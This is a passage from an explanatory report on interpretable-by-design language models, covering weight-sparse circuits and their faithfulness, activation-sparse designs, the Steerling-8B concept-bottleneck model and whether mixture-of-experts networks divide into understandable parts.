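The four main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine. The other 32 could matter for different behaviour. Because there are only 41 in total, Gao and colleagues hope someone could trace the circuit without starting from a task. They also looked at what the nodes do across all the training data. One node was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere, though they acknowledge that they picked it because its pattern was so clean.

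### Counting brackets, and fooling the counter

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the tokens so far. A later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. If it is, the model treats the list as nested and predicts two closing brackets.

An average is a poor way to count, because it also depends on how much other text there is. Some invented numbers show the problem. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15:

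| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one bracket | yes |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two brackets | yes |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | two brackets | no |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one bracket | no |

Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict both kinds of mistake, and the model made them. The long lists caused errors in both the pruned circuit and the complete model. They also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that dense models may count brackets in a similar way.

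This is the paper's best evidence that reading a circuit can tell people something new. People can easily invent a plausible explanation of a few neurons after the fact, but a wrong explanation would be unlikely to predict failures on inputs nobody had tried.

The bracket circuit is much less tidy than the string circuit. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The simplified description leaves out other neurons and attention channels, which have another 1,217 connections. The researchers removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They doubt that anyone could have found this circuit without a task to guide the search.

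The team only partly explained a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. The circuit first copies the variable's name to the place where its type appears, then later uses the name to look up the type. Each of the three circuits took about one researcher-day to interpret, and the team had chosen all three because they looked simple.

### How far the method reaches

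Three circuits are a very small part of a language model. OpenAI's plain-language account of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), acknowledges that much of these models' computation remains uninterpreted, even though the models are much smaller than leading ones.

Size is the most immediate obstacle. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Some of that difficulty may be practical. Many neurons in their models stop responding to any input during training, and better training methods could put them to use. GPUs also compute inefficiently when zeros are scattered among the weights.

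Other limits may be more fundamental. Some nodes still take part in several unrelated tasks, especially in the circuits for harder behaviour. Gao and colleagues think a little superposition may be useful to a network, in which case training will keep reintroducing it. Many nodes also carry information in how strongly they respond, so a label such as "inside a list" is incomplete. One node in the bracket circuit responds at three distinct levels, depending on whether the text is outside any list, in a flat list or in a nested one.

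Even perfect sparsity might leave the most important behaviour unreadable. If closing a string takes 9 connections, reviewing a legal contract could take millions. Each connection could make sense on its own while the whole remained too large for anyone to understand. Gao and colleagues suggest that automated tools might help with very large circuits, but they also raise the possibility that capable models do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

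Leo Gao, who led the project, wrote in a short announcement of the paper that the method was unlikely ever to be used to train frontier models directly. He aims to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, from which people could learn how such systems work in general. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he calls the need to train a special model a downside, which he accepts because the circuits come out so clean. Since the researchers behind the best-known interpretable-by-design language models mainly want them for scientific study, these models are weak support for a plan to replace ordinary ones.

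### Can a circuit be clear and wrong?

A small circuit that does a task may not be the one the model uses. The pruning procedure searches so many combinations of nodes that it may find one that gives the right answers by accident.

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) tested this on two-layer models trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held up. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of the three tasks. On the third task, only two did, and by a smaller margin.

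Drori then tested the pruning procedure on a nonsense task. After a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods", the circuit had to predict "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. As expected, the real version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed fewer nodes, about 10, but 30 is still very few for behaviour that the model never learned.

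Some nodes also changed meaning when Drori removed the rest of the network. One responded to female names in the pruned circuit and to male names in the full model. In another circuit, an attention head that normally attended to the name instead attended evenly to the whole sentence.

The most worrying test concerned new inputs. Drori used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. All the sentences used for pruning had one male and one female name, so two rules gave the right answer:

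- use the gender of the first name
- use the opposite of the gender of the second name

Only the first rule works on sentences where both names have the same gender. The full model handled 81% of those sentences correctly, so it must have been using something like the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these runs produced circuits that used only the second rule and failed almost completely on same-gender sentences, so a reader who understood one of those circuits perfectly would still have been wrong about the full model.

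As Drori points out, these results are stronger evidence against the pruning procedure than against sparse training. Drori also set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues had set them to their average activation. Drori suspects that using averages would have given more faithful circuits but added around 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues had warned that their circuits did not meet the strictest test of faithfulness, which replaces every supposedly irrelevant activation with one from a random input.

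A commenter on Drori's post proposed a harder test, in which an adversary tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which discarded nodes to switch back on. A circuit that survives is much less likely to depend on a lucky combination. Until someone repeats the comparison with such a test, we can't rule out that the 16-fold figure partly reflects how good pruning is at finding shortcuts. The evidence for the bracket counter is stronger because predictions based on it held in the complete model.

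### How many of the remaining weights make sense?

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) took one nonzero weight at a time, without any pruning, and asked whether a short rule could describe when that weight matters.

They set the weight to zero and recorded which predictions changed. A language model then looked at those places in the text and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". To test a rule, the researchers switched the weight back on only where the rule held and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

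recovery = 1 − (remaining damage / damage from deleting the weight)

They also switched the weight on only where the rule did *not* hold. A good rule has a high recovery in the first test and a low one in the second. For example, suppose deleting a weight adds 10 units of loss. Restoring it where the rule holds leaves 1 unit, for a recovery of 0.9, and restoring it everywhere else leaves 9.5 units, for a recovery of 0.05. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.05, which is 0.9, above the pass mark of 0.75. They excluded rules that held in more than half of all places, because the rule "always" would otherwise pass.

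The researchers tried the best rule for each weight on text that the rule-writing model had not seen:

| Model | Weights that pass on one new sample | Weights that pass reliably across ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model (code) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model (general text) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

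Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. Python code has so many fixed keywords that short rules may suit it unusually well, which could inflate the result in the top row, but the difference between 9.6% and 1.5% is harder to dismiss.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the zero weights are trivially interpretable too, since they do nothing. If these count as explained, people can explain more than 99% of the weights in a network where 99% are zero. This count is generous, because a dense model of the same ability would not need the zero weights. At least 85% of the nonzero weights still have no reliable explanation.

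The true share may be higher. The rules can refer only to nearby tokens, so a weight that matters "when the sentence is about a person" would fail even though its role is clear. Weights with a large effect also passed more often, with about a quarter of those in the sparse models passing. But a rule describes only *when* a weight matters, not what it does. Most of the successful rules were very simple, such as whether the current token is a number.

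Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe Drori's sparse model as a sparse core joined to a dense output head, which turns the final activations into a score for each possible token. Drori's own post doesn't mention such a head. They write that the dense head recovers some of the ability lost in fully sparse training. It resembles the dense table of token pairs in the OpenAI models. This is a sensible compromise if the dense part only does something simple, such as translating "a female pronoun comes next" into "she". If training moves real computation into the dense part, the sparse core will still be easy to read but will account for less of the output.

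### Bridges to ordinary models

Because sparse models take so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried to use one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model alongside a set of "bridges". At each layer, one half of a bridge converts the dense model's activations into sparse ones, and the other half converts them back.

The training rewards the bridges for converting accurately. It also runs mixtures of the two models, for example starting a calculation in the dense model and crossing a bridge partway to finish in the sparse one. The mixture's prediction has to match the dense model's own. If this works at every layer, the two models are probably doing similar things in the same order.

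The researchers tested the bridges by changing one readable channel in the sparse model and carrying the change over to the dense model. They gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, then set the sparse model's "quotation type" channel to the value it would have for a single mark. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

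Both models had only four layers, and Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. A complete sparse copy of a leading model would be far too expensive, so they suggest copying only its behaviour on a narrow but important subject, such as deception. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes extracting circuits from the dense model's own weights, without a separate sparse model.

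OpenAI lists two ways around the inefficiency of sparse training: extracting sparse circuits from dense models, and finding more efficient ways to train interpretable ones. These could push research in opposite directions. More efficient training could make readable models a realistic alternative to dense ones. Good methods for linking dense and sparse models would let companies keep building dense models and use small sparse ones to inspect them, which would remove much of the reason to switch.

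### Letting only a few neurons respond

Activation sparsity has a longer history. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic introduced the softmax linear unit, which multiplies each neuron's activation by its share of a total weighted heavily towards large values. If three neurons have activations of 4, 1 and 1, they become about 3.6, 0.05 and 0.05. More neurons then appeared to respond to a single concept, without any loss in language modelling. However, low activations can hide a neuron's other meanings without removing them, as the unit's inventors recognised and *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) notes.

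Codebook features, a method from 2023, set a hard limit on how many learned codes each layer can pass on. The model compares the layer's activations with a long list of these codes and passes on only the few that match best. Mack, Tou and colleagues say in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) that this produced interpretable features in models of up to 410 million parameters, but that its inventors did not address the memory and compute needed to store and search such a list at every layer.

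Korznikov and colleagues' Sparse Transformer, a five-layer model trained on short children's stories, sets a hard limit on how many neurons can be active. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight with the largest activations keep their values. Having so many neurons but so few active at once strongly encourages each one to specialise.

To measure the result, the researchers had a language model describe a neuron from the passages that activate it most. The same model then used only that description to predict which of 20 new passages would activate the neuron. Guessing scores 0.5 on average.

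| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The Sparse Transformer scored 0.366 above guessing, while the dense model of equal loss scored 0.105 above it. Width explains little of the difference, since the wide dense model did only slightly better than the narrow one. Among 20 neurons the researchers checked by hand, one responded to words for planning, another to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story.

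They also looked for circuits. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with 98% probability. Eleven neurons were enough to reproduce at least 95% of that probability, and the median for 15 other sentences was 12 neurons. Each circuit explains one prediction, whereas the string circuit in the OpenAI model covers every sentence of its type. The researchers found the circuits by switching off all the other neurons, so Drori's worry applies to these circuits too.

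Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 versions to see what the limit costs. Their results fit the formula

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M measures the width of the layers and K is the number of neurons that may respond. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss slightly, and making the layers about 2.3 times wider brings it back down. That is a modest price if it holds in larger models. But these models only had to write children's stories, and the researchers say that features for abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world are beyond them.

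The Sparse Transformer also gives the superposition hypothesis a more realistic test than the toy networks of 2022 did. The researchers trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the 8,192-neuron sparse layers. Each sparse neuron's role was spread mostly across about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron mixed the roles of about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined parts of the body, verbs after "they", the word "again" and expressions of time. The hypothesis predicts this arrangement when a network has more features than neurons, but the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces it.

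### Computing features instead of storing them

A wide layer of features needs a lot of memory. Mack and colleagues' larger model has 24 layers, and each layer can use 32,768 features. Each feature is a direction in a 2,048-dimensional space. Storing those directions in the usual way, with one table for detecting features and another for writing them back, would increase the model's size from 1.3 billion parameters to 4.5 billion.

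Their design, the ParityTransformer, doesn't store the directions. It calculates each one from the feature's number whenever it needs it. The computer writes the number in binary, and each coordinate of the direction depends on a fixed selection of the binary digits. If the selection contains an even number of 1s, the coordinate is positive, and if it contains an odd number, the coordinate is negative. All coordinates have the same size. (Mathematicians call this even-or-odd property parity.)

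With two binary digits and four coordinates, three of the features would look like this:

| Feature | Binary | Uses no digits | Uses the last digit | Uses the first digit | Uses both digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01 | + | − | + | − |
| 2 | 10 | + | + | − | − |
| 3 | 11 | + | − | − | + |

Any two of these rows agree in two places and disagree in two, so the directions are at right angles and the features don't interfere. The real model uses 22 digits, which give about four million possible directions. That is far too many to all be at right angles in 2,048 coordinates, but Mack and colleagues prove that every pair is within about 2.6 degrees of a right angle. The table of which digits to use is so small that it fits in the fastest memory on a chip.

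The model also avoids scoring all 32,768 features for every token:

1. It scores 2,048 basic features, which takes almost no work because each one is simply a coordinate of the token's activations. It keeps the 16 strongest.
2. It scores only the features that a fixed family tree lists as "children" of those 16, and keeps the 32 strongest.
3. It adds up the directions of the 48 active features and passes the sum to the layer's ordinary neurons.

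The neurons receive only the 48 features, so no information can reach them any other way. This part of the model therefore meets the causal test for an interpretable design. Mack and colleagues also tried placing the same bottleneck before the attention heads, but the features became harder to interpret, so attention still takes dense activations as input.

The researchers' working assumption is that any large set of nearly perpendicular directions can produce meaningful features, because the rest of the network can learn to attach a concept to each direction. This seems to hold fairly well, but a feature can be positive or negative. The two signs usually stand for unrelated concepts, so the researchers treat every feature as two.

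A ParityTransformer with 1.3 billion parameters did about as well on standard language tests as a dense model with a similar loss. It needed several times more training than the dense model to reach that loss, but weight-sparse models need a far larger multiple. The ParityTransformer is also much larger than any of the weight-sparse models, so activation sparsity currently looks like the more practical route to a useful language model. However, automated descriptions of the ParityTransformer's features were somewhat less accurate than descriptions of features that sparse autoencoders found in a dense model.

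However, people can read less of a ParityTransformer's computation. They can see which 48 features are active, but dense weights still connect those features to the neurons that use them, and nobody can draw that computation on a whiteboard the way they can draw the string circuit. Training also determines what each feature means, so people have to work out names for the features afterwards, and some features may not match anything that has a name.

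## Can a language model be made to predict through named concepts?

To build a concept bottleneck model, designers first choose a list of named concepts and then train the model to predict through them.

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models for classification in 2020. One part of the model estimates named concepts from the input, and another part predicts the answer from those estimates alone. A bird classifier might first estimate "red breast", "hooked beak" and "long tail", and then choose a species. Training therefore needs each picture to be labeled with its concepts as well as its species. In the original design, the last step is a weighted sum, so people can see how much each concept contributed to the prediction.

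The list also limits what the model can do. Three yes/no concepts have only eight combinations, and the model can't distinguish two species that match on all three. The problem is worse for language, where two recipes could share the concepts "Mediterranean cuisine" and "friendly tone" but have different next words, "olive" in one and "garlic" in the other. Even a very long list of topics would rarely determine the next word. In 2024 Aya Ismail and others proposed a version for generative models that adds unlabeled concepts, which the model fills with information the named ones miss.

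Ismail co-founded Guide Labs, which has since applied this idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model works.

The team first needed a list of concepts broad enough for general text. They had a language model tag 44 million short passages, which produced about 500 million tags, such as "lure use" or "neutral tone". They grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts and trained a smaller model to label the whole training text, about 11 billion passages. To check the concept names, they showed people the words most typical of a concept and asked them to rate how well various names fitted, from 1 to 5. The automatically written names averaged 3.98, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and names taken from similar concepts averaged 2.72. The team tested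 only a sample of the concepts, so these ratings don't show that every name on the list fits.

### Splitting a prediction into three parts

Steerling-8B begins with an ordinary transformer of 32 layers. For each position in the text, the transformer produces a list of 4,096 numbers, h. An ordinary language model would multiply h by a list of weights, w, for each possible next token, and the result would be that token's score. Higher scores mean higher probabilities. Steerling-8B has a concept module between the transformer and this last step, which splits h into three lists:

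h = k + u + r

- k is the sum of the labelled concepts. Each concept has a fixed direction (its own list of 4,096 numbers) and contributes that direction multiplied by its activation, which lies between 0 and 1.
- u is the same kind of sum over 101,196 more concepts, which the model discovers without labels.
- r is the residual, meaning whatever the concepts leave out.

The last step only multiplies and adds, so each token's score splits in the same way:

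score = k·w + u·w + r·w

In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 discovered concepts can contribute to a token. A small invented example uses three concepts and the text "The judge read the":

| Part | Activation | Adds to "verdict" | Adds to "novel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled: court proceedings | 0.9 | 3.6 | −0.9 |
| Labelled: fiction | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Discovered: number 512 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
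| Residual | | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| **Score** | | **4.8** | **0.9** |

A difference of 3.9 makes "verdict" about 49 times as likely as "novel". If someone sets only "court proceedings" to zero, the scores become 1.2 for "verdict" and 1.8 for "novel", so "novel" is now more likely. People can calculate this effect without running the model again.

The three parts add up exactly to h because Guide Labs defines the residual as h minus the other two, so the sum would be exact even if the concept directions were random. The step-by-step diagram of Steerling-8B in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) illustrates this by showing concept information leaving the token's activations in one step and returning in the next. The exact sum is therefore weak evidence that the module explains a prediction. The module does so only if the residual is small and the concepts mean what their names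 suggest.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version without a residual, in which every prediction had to go through the labelled and discovered concepts. Madsen and colleagues later trained models of about 1.5 billion parameters with and without the residual. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, the model scored about 31% without the residual and 36% with it, so they kept it. At least at that size, even 100,000 extra concepts did not fully make up for the information a strict bottleneck discards.

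### Training, and how concepts leak

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. Developers train such a model by hiding random tokens and having it fill them in, and it can fill in the tokens of a block in any order. Four losses shape the training:

1. The prediction loss rewards the model for giving the hidden tokens a high probability.
2. The concept loss compares the labelled concepts' activations with the labels. A label applies to a whole passage, so the model combines its activations on the hidden tokens into one probability that the concept occurs at least once. If the activations on two tokens are 0.5 and 0.2, the result is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6.
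3. The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to add up to whatever the correct labelled concepts leave out of h.
4. The independence loss penalises correlation between the labelled part and the discovered part, so that the discovered concepts don't repeat what the labelled ones already carry.

Training also switches the residual off at random, 10% of the time at first and 30% later, which discourages the model from relying on it.

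A concept may still carry information that its name doesn't describe, which researchers call concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. This could happen if the direction for "sports" slightly raises the score of "he". The model could then predict pronouns better by activating "sports" a little more strongly in articles about men. The name would still be accurate, but a reader relying on it would miss the concept's effect on pronouns.

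The remedy is to replace the model's own activations with the correct labels during part of training. A label is either 0 or 1, so it can't carry hidden information about gender. Guide Labs did this all the time at first and then about half the time. When it gradually removed the labels altogether in a smaller test model, the concepts matched their names much less well, scoring 2.6 on a five-point scale instead of 3.7. But a finished model has to work without labels, so Guide Labs phased them out over the last 150 billion tokens of Steerling-8B's training, and the match between concepts and names did not get worse.

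In *simulus shortform* on LessWrong, simulus objected that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable when the named concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. This design avoids that problem because the concepts feed directly into the scores. Leakage is still a concern, since a concept can affect the scores through information that its name doesn't describe.

### Do the concepts do the work?

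Madsen and colleagues track four measurements, here at three stages of Steerling-8B's training:

| Measurement | After pretraining | After the last 150 billion tokens | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Dependence between labelled and discovered parts (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Share of output magnitude from the concept module | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
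| Match between concepts and their names (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The researchers also trained smaller models over a thousandfold range of compute, and all four measurements improved with compute for both diffusion models and ordinary next-token models. This is welcome because a larger model might have had more ways to bypass the module. But the dependence between the two parts nearly doubled during instruction training, and the researchers can only guess why.

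The concept loss is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage and a model can score well by predicting "absent" almost everywhere. If ten were present, a model that gave every concept the same 10-in-33,732 chance of being present would have a loss of about 0.003. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the announcement of the model's release, reports a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting labelled concepts in new text.

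The share of output from the concept module needs even more care, because it counts discovered concepts as explained. The reconstruction loss trains those concepts to copy whatever the labelled ones miss, and copying it well raises the share whether or not the discovered concepts mean anything to a person. In one of the team's own experiments, giving a 1.5-billion-parameter model a larger table of directions for its discovered concepts raised the share from about 80% to 90%, but the labelled concepts matched their names no better.

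Discovered concepts can be meaningful. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names them from the tokens that each one raises most, and reports concepts for British spelling, broken characters and the word "you" in six languages. Most discovered concepts scored between 0.20 and 0.30 on a measure of coherence, against 0.35 to 0.45 for labelled ones, but a language model rated the two groups about equally clear based on their top tokens. The names are still post-hoc labels, like those that researchers give to the features of a sparse autoencoder, and they cover three-quarters of the concepts in the module.

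Guide Labs also removed the residual from the finished model and found only a small effect on several benchmarks. This supports the claim that little of the model's ability depends on the residual. Removing the discovered concepts as well would show how much the model can do with only the concepts that people named in advance.

None of the four measurements directly tests for leakage. A "sports" concept that also encoded information about gender could still be present in the right passages, make sensible words such as "team" more likely, and be independent of the discovered concepts.

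### How capable is the model?

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size. They write that each used 2 to 16 times as much training compute as Steerling-8B, but they also describe some of the budgets as comparable. The scores are percentages, and averages recalculated from the individual tests match the reported ones.

| Model | Released | Knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) | Average of seven tests | Average of six tests after instruction training |
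|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 2026 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2023 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 2024 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 | not given |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2024 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2025 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 | 54.7 |

The claim that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of its peers is roughly right for the base models. Steerling-8B scores 11% below the six peers' average of 57.8, but the two models from 2023 lower that average. It scores 17% below the average of the other four, which is 62.4. After instruction training, which prepares a model to answer users, Steerling-8B scores 26% below its peers' average and beats only Llama 2.

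These peers are also old, the newest dating from early 2025, and leading models in 2026 are far more capable than any of them. Steerling-8B is much larger and more useful than the weight-sparse transformers that OpenAI trained on Python code, but a buyer choosing on ability alone would have no reason to pick it.

The table can't show how much of the shortfall comes from the concept module, because Steerling-8B also had less compute and Madsen and colleagues describe two training mistakes unrelated to interpretability. Late in pretraining they hid too many tokens at once, and the model's MMLU score fell by about a quarter from its peak. They also included little mathematics and code. They corrected both mistakes in the last 150 billion tokens, and every benchmark improved. Comparing models with and without the module is a cleaner test, and Guide Labs' scaling fits suggest that the performance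 lost to the module does not grow with scale. LLaDA, which is also a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, scores ten points higher than Steerling-8B, which suggests that diffusion itself does not explain Steerling-8B's shortfall.

### What stays hidden

The concept module comes after all 32 transformer layers. People can see which concepts contributed to a token's score, but not how the transformer computed their activations.

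The named concepts leave out much of how the model reaches a prediction, because each concept always raises the same tokens in the same proportions. Suppose a concept called "European capitals" raises "Paris" after "The capital of France is". At the same activation, it raises "Paris" just as much after "The capital of Spain is". The choice of Paris over Madrid has to come from other concepts, small differences in activation or the residual. The layers below the module connect France with Paris, and nobody can follow how. Similarly, a list of active concepts could be accurate for a multi-step calculation or a plan to deceive someone and still leave out the reasoning.

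Madsen and colleagues accept this limit. They define an inherently interpretable model by the particular questions people can answer about it, and they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". But their definition does require that the concepts be accurately described and that they account for at least some minimum fraction of the prediction, which it leaves unspecified. The evidence for these two requirements comes from different sets of concepts. People checked names from the labelled list, while the 88% share also includes the discovered concepts.

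Guide Labs has made its boldest claims about training data. In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), the company offers to trace a harmful output to "specific training documents that shaped it". Madsen and colleagues claim much less. They say that their method finds similar text and does not estimate what caused the output. A separate model first turned each of the 11 billion training passages into a list of numbers. For a given output, a small network converts Steerling-8B's activations into the same format, and a search returns the closest passages. These may help someone check a fact, but the model could have learned the fact from other documents. A search engine over the training data could do something similar for an ordinary model.

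Steering gives a more direct test of whether the concepts control the output. The researchers push the model's activations in a concept's direction and have another language model judge whether the text expresses the concept and still reads well. After pretraining, about a third of the concepts never responded at any strength they tried. Further training on steering raised the combined score on these two criteria from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. But putting the concept's name and description in the prompt scored 1.16 on the model before that training. Steering therefore worked about as well as prompting, which is a modest result for an architecture built for control.

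Nearly all of this evidence comes from the developer, Guide Labs, which calls itself a "product-focused research company" and in June 2026 launched Clarity, a product that gives users access to Steerling-8B. Outside tests are scarce. One of them, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), concludes that methods that work on a model's internals could not correct its errors, even though the internal representations were nearly perfect. This counts against the promise that people can repair a model once they can read its concepts. However, the study describes Steerling-8B's concept list as medical, when the list covers everything from law to computer code, so it may not be a fair test of what the model was built to do.

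The Prototype Transformer, a design from February 2026, puts the readable parts inside the layers. It replaces attention, the step in which tokens exchange information, with learned vectors called prototypes. Each prototype gathers information from earlier text over its own span, short or long. During training, prototypes come to represent concepts that people can name, such as "woman", without labels. Its developers report that it scales well and gets good results in text generation and on standard language tests. If the prototypes stay clear in larger models, people could follow some of the computation that Steerling-8B leaves to an opaque transformer. They would first have to work out what each prototype means, without a predefined list of concepts to check their interpretations against.

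## Do mixture-of-experts and other modular networks divide into understandable parts?

Mixture of experts is already the usual design for large language models, whereas Steerling-8B and the sparse transformers would require developers to adopt an unfamiliar one. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, note that the top ten models with published architectures on one public ranking all used it. Developers chose it because it saves compute, so if its experts turned out to be understandable, developers would gain that legibility without giving up anything extra.

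### How a token reaches its experts

In each layer of an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same block of neurons. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that block with many smaller ones, the experts, and adds a router, a small set of weights that decides which experts each token will use. Suppose a layer has 64 experts and uses two per token, and the token is "triangle" in a geometry problem:

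1. The router multiplies the token's activations by its own weights, which gives a score for each of the 64 experts.
2. It keeps the two highest scores, say 3.0 for expert 17 and 2.0 for expert 42. The other 62 experts do no work on this token.
3. It turns the two scores into shares that add up to 1. Expert 17 gets e^3.0 / (e^3.0 + e^2.0) = 0.73, and expert 42 gets 0.27.
4. Both experts process the token, and the layer's output is 0.73 times expert 17's output plus 0.27 times expert 42's.

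The next layer has 64 experts and its own router, which picks a new pair for the token. The attention heads aren't divided into experts, and every token uses all of them.

Left alone, routers tend to overuse a few experts, because an expert that does well early gets more tokens and improves faster. *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts* (2023) describes a network with five experts for recognising the ten handwritten digits. Two digits per expert would have been a natural division, but the network used only three of its experts. Developers therefore add a penalty to the training loss:

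penalty = n × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + fₙPₙ)

Here n is the number of experts, f is the share of tokens sent to an expert, and P is the average probability that the router assigns to that expert. With 64 experts and tokens spread evenly among them, the penalty is 1. If every token went to the same two experts, the penalty would be 32.

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) point out in *EMO* that developers often calculate this penalty over only a few documents at a time. If those documents are about medicine, a medical expert would get far more than its share of tokens, so the penalty leads training to scatter each document's tokens across many experts. Experts for punctuation or prepositions don't have this problem, because nearly every document contains both. When Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by their routing in a standard model, they did get groups such as prepositions, proper names and definite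 articles.

Even a division that helps the model may not be one that people would choose. In *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025), a network that learned its own way to divide simple drawings among its experts sent faces and cats to the same expert. It performed better than a network whose experts followed human categories.

### Can people label the experts?

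*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) makes the best case that mixture-of-experts networks divide into understandable parts. It first compares neurons in 12 models, using 58 concepts such as parts of speech and features of computer code. In the mixture models, a single neuron was often nearly enough to detect a concept, while dense models needed several neurons together. The advantage grew as routing became sparser. For example, Mixtral, which uses 2 of its 8 experts per token, scored below Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128.

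This comparison probably favors the mixture models. Herbst and colleagues took the best neuron from any layer and any expert, and a mixture has many more experts to search than a dense model has layers. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router sent it, so the tokens were already partly sorted. Sparser models usually have more experts, so the wider search could also explain part of the trend with sparsity.

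Their labels for whole experts are more persuasive. They labelled several hundred experts much as Korznikov and colleagues had labelled single neurons. A language model wrote each description and tested it on other passages. Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8, where 1 is perfect. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics, and another handles the names of Iranian provinces and counties.

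The researchers also wrote new sentences to test 30 of the labels. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the label implied that the expert would act on "the" and make "room" more likely. In most cases, the labelled expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. The router did not select the labelled expert 80% of the time on sentences written for other experts.

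Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, found a similar division of labour in three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer's output. Because that output is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, they could calculate how much each expert contributed to each feature. Depending on the layer, 85% to 93% of the features each had one or two dominant experts. In one layer, 87% of the features that expert 50 dominated concerned Java programming, compared with 2% of a sample of features from the other experts. Another expert specialised in geometry.

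But expert 72 covered both computer algorithms and physical fitness. The algorithms topic was also nearly invisible in the list of tokens that the router sent to the expert, which were mostly words like "the" and "of". Zhuo and colleagues needed a post-hoc tool with about a million features per layer to detect it. They studied only one model.

### Experts, neurons or paths?

Other researchers have looked for specialised experts and found almost none. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, counted an expert as specialised if the router favoured it at least twice as strongly for one academic subject as for any other. By that test, OLMoE, one of the models whose experts Herbst and colleagues labelled, had no specialised experts. Both findings can be true, because an expert can have a recognisable job without specialising in a subject. For example, an expert that closes LaTeX brackets is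 useful in both mathematics and physics.

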